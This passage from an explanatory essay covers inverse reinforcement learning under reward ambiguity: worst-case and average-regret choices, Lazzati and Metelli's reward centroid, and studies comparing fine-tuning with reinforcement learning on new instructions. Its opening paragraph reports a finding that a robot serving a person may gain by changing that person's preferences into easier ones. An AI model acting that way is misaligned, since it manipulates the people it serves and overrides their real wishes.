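Asking becomes riskier if the robot can influence the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a robot trying to satisfy a person's preferences may do better by changing them into ones that are easier to satisfy. This can happen even if the robot gives only a small probability to the new preferences being the person's real ones, as long as satisfying them would earn a large enough reward.

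### Acting when several rewards remain

A robot that can't get more evidence still has to act. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli sort existing methods into three groups by how they choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations.

*Best-case* methods pick any reward that fits the demonstrations and optimize it. At the rug, the robot crosses or stays depending on which reward the algorithm happened to return. This works if that reward is right, but experiments have often found that such rewards generalize badly.

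*Worst-case* methods choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Crossing has a regret of 13 if the rug cost is 20, and leaving the sink has a regret of 3 if the cost is 4, so the robot leaves the sink. Like the cautious planning in Lavaland, this can make a robot too timid. The policy is also hard to compute in general. Because the feasible set is unbounded, someone has to bound the rewards to keep the largest regret finite, and the choice of bounds may affect the result in unintended ways.

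*Average* methods give each reward a weight and minimize the average regret. If the cost of 4 has a weight of 90%, crossing has an average regret of 1.3 and leaving the sink alone has 2.7, so the robot crosses. With equal weights, it leaves the sink alone. Minimizing average regret gives the same policy as planning once with the average reward, because a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards it collects. With the 90% weight, the average rug cost is 5.6, so crossing earns 7 − 5.6 = 1.4.

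The weights determine the outcome, and they are hard to choose without prior knowledge. The usual choice is to make every reward between −1 and 1 equally likely for each state and action. This favors some policies over others, even though it treats all rewards in that range alike. Suppose an agent in room X can either stay or move to room Y, which offers two activities and no way back. Each of the four options gets an independent random reward between −1 and 1, and the discount is 0.9. Moving to Y is then the better choice 65% of the time, because the agent can pick the better of the two activities. Before seeing any demonstration, a learner with these weights already expects the demonstrator to leave X.

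Lazzati and Metelli replace the box of rewards with a set that bounds the value of each state and the advantage of each action. In the original environment, every deterministic policy then gets the same total weight. This is only a partial solution, because equal totals don't guarantee that the weight is spread fairly among the rewards that explain the demonstrator's policy. Once the learner has seen that policy, its choice of action depends on this spread and not on the total, since multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change which action is best on average.

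The average over the new set, its *centroid*, has a simple formula. Rewards in the feasible set differ only in their state values V and in their penalties for the actions the demonstrator doesn't take. The new set treats positive and negative values of V alike, so they cancel in the average, and only the penalties remain. After rescaling, the centroid is

r(s, a) = 1 if the demonstrator takes action a in state s, and 0 if the demonstrator visits s but takes another action

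For a demonstrator with an entropy bonus, it is log π(a | s). The first version takes little data to estimate because the learner only has to see each state that the demonstrator visits. If there are ten such states and the rarest appears in 10% of runs, 53 runs are enough to see all ten with at least 95% probability.

This reward favors repeating whatever the demonstrator did. In the building with the left door locked, it makes the agent push the door forever, as the advantage did. At the rug, it rewards turning aside, even into a wall. Fu and colleagues had already considered log π(a | s) as a reward, but looked for a better one because it can cause errors in new environments. Lazzati and Metelli defend it because it minimizes average regret for a learner with no further information. If we accept the weights they use in that average, IRL without further information about the demonstrator's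 goals ends up close to copying.

The two differ because the centroid still lets the agent plan. Lazzati and Metelli compared them on a 10 × 10 grid, where the demonstrator moved right for a few steps and stopped. In the new grid, each of the four movement actions moved the agent in the opposite direction, and some versions also had forbidden squares.

The transferred clone used the demonstrator's action in familiar squares and a random action elsewhere. This made little sense in the new grid, and a clone cannot take forbidden squares into account. An arbitrary reward from the feasible set produced behavior that had little relation to the demonstrator's. The centroid policy returned to familiar squares when it started outside them, and repeated the demonstrated actions there. When an obstacle stood in the way, it went around only if the discount factor was close to 1, and otherwise went to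 nearby familiar squares instead.

These comparisons are pictures of a few small grids, without scores. They show how much each policy resembles the demonstrator. Because there was no true reward to check against, they can't show which policy the demonstrator would have preferred.

### Language models and new instructions

Language models face a version of the same problem. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes writing text as a decision process in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). The dynamics are known exactly, because each token is added to the end of the text, so only the reward is missing. Qualities such as helpfulness are hard to write as a formula, so developers often train a reward model on people's judgments, much as IRL infers a reward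 from demonstrations. *Supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to predict example answers, is behavioral cloning.

The dynamics of text never change, so usually the task changes instead. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". The prompt stated the rule each time. Both methods started from the same model and used the same amount of computation.

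| Test with the new rule | Starting model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card figures are success rates, and the navigation figures are the share of correct steps. Reinforcement learning also did better than fine-tuning when the rule stayed the same and the images changed. Training on routes in New York with reinforcement learning raised the navigation score in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 11.1%.

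A program that checked the answers supplied the reward, so this does not test inferred rewards. A learner with only demonstrations would have had to infer the reward. Reinforcement learning also depended on imitation. It failed to improve the model in the card game without some supervised fine-tuning first, and it couldn't fix a model that had already had too much fine-tuning.

The reward probably doesn't explain why the model followed the new rule, either. During training, the checker gave full credit both to a model that read the value of a jack from the prompt and to one that had simply learned that jacks are 10, so the reward, like the demonstrations, didn't settle which the model should do. The starting model already got 80.8% of the text navigation steps right under the new rule, so fine-tuning mainly destroyed an ability that reinforcement learning preserved.

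*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence for this. The team fine-tuned models on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Early in training, the models usually answered in the form a new instruction required, but they soon did so less often. The team then built fake environments, in which the prompt told the model to use new names for its moves but the game accepted only the old ones. In the fake version of Sokoban, the fine-tuned models did nearly as well as in the original game, so they could still play but had stopped following the instructions.

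To fix this, the researchers varied the instructions, replacing "up", "down", "left" and "right" in each Sokoban example with four random words and explaining them in the prompt. Success with unseen instructions rose markedly, and success in the fake environments collapsed. This supports the case for copying from varied data, since the new examples showed that the names of the moves could change.

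Lin and colleagues also tested harder puzzles, with larger grids and more boxes. Models trained on the answers alone did much worse, but adding reasoning to the examples helped considerably. Training with both reasoning and varied instructions matched or beat reinforcement learning on their tests. The reasoning came from another model, which the researchers had first trained on each task by reinforcement learning. They sampled 16 answers to each question and kept only the correct ones, so a reward had already shaped the demonstrations.
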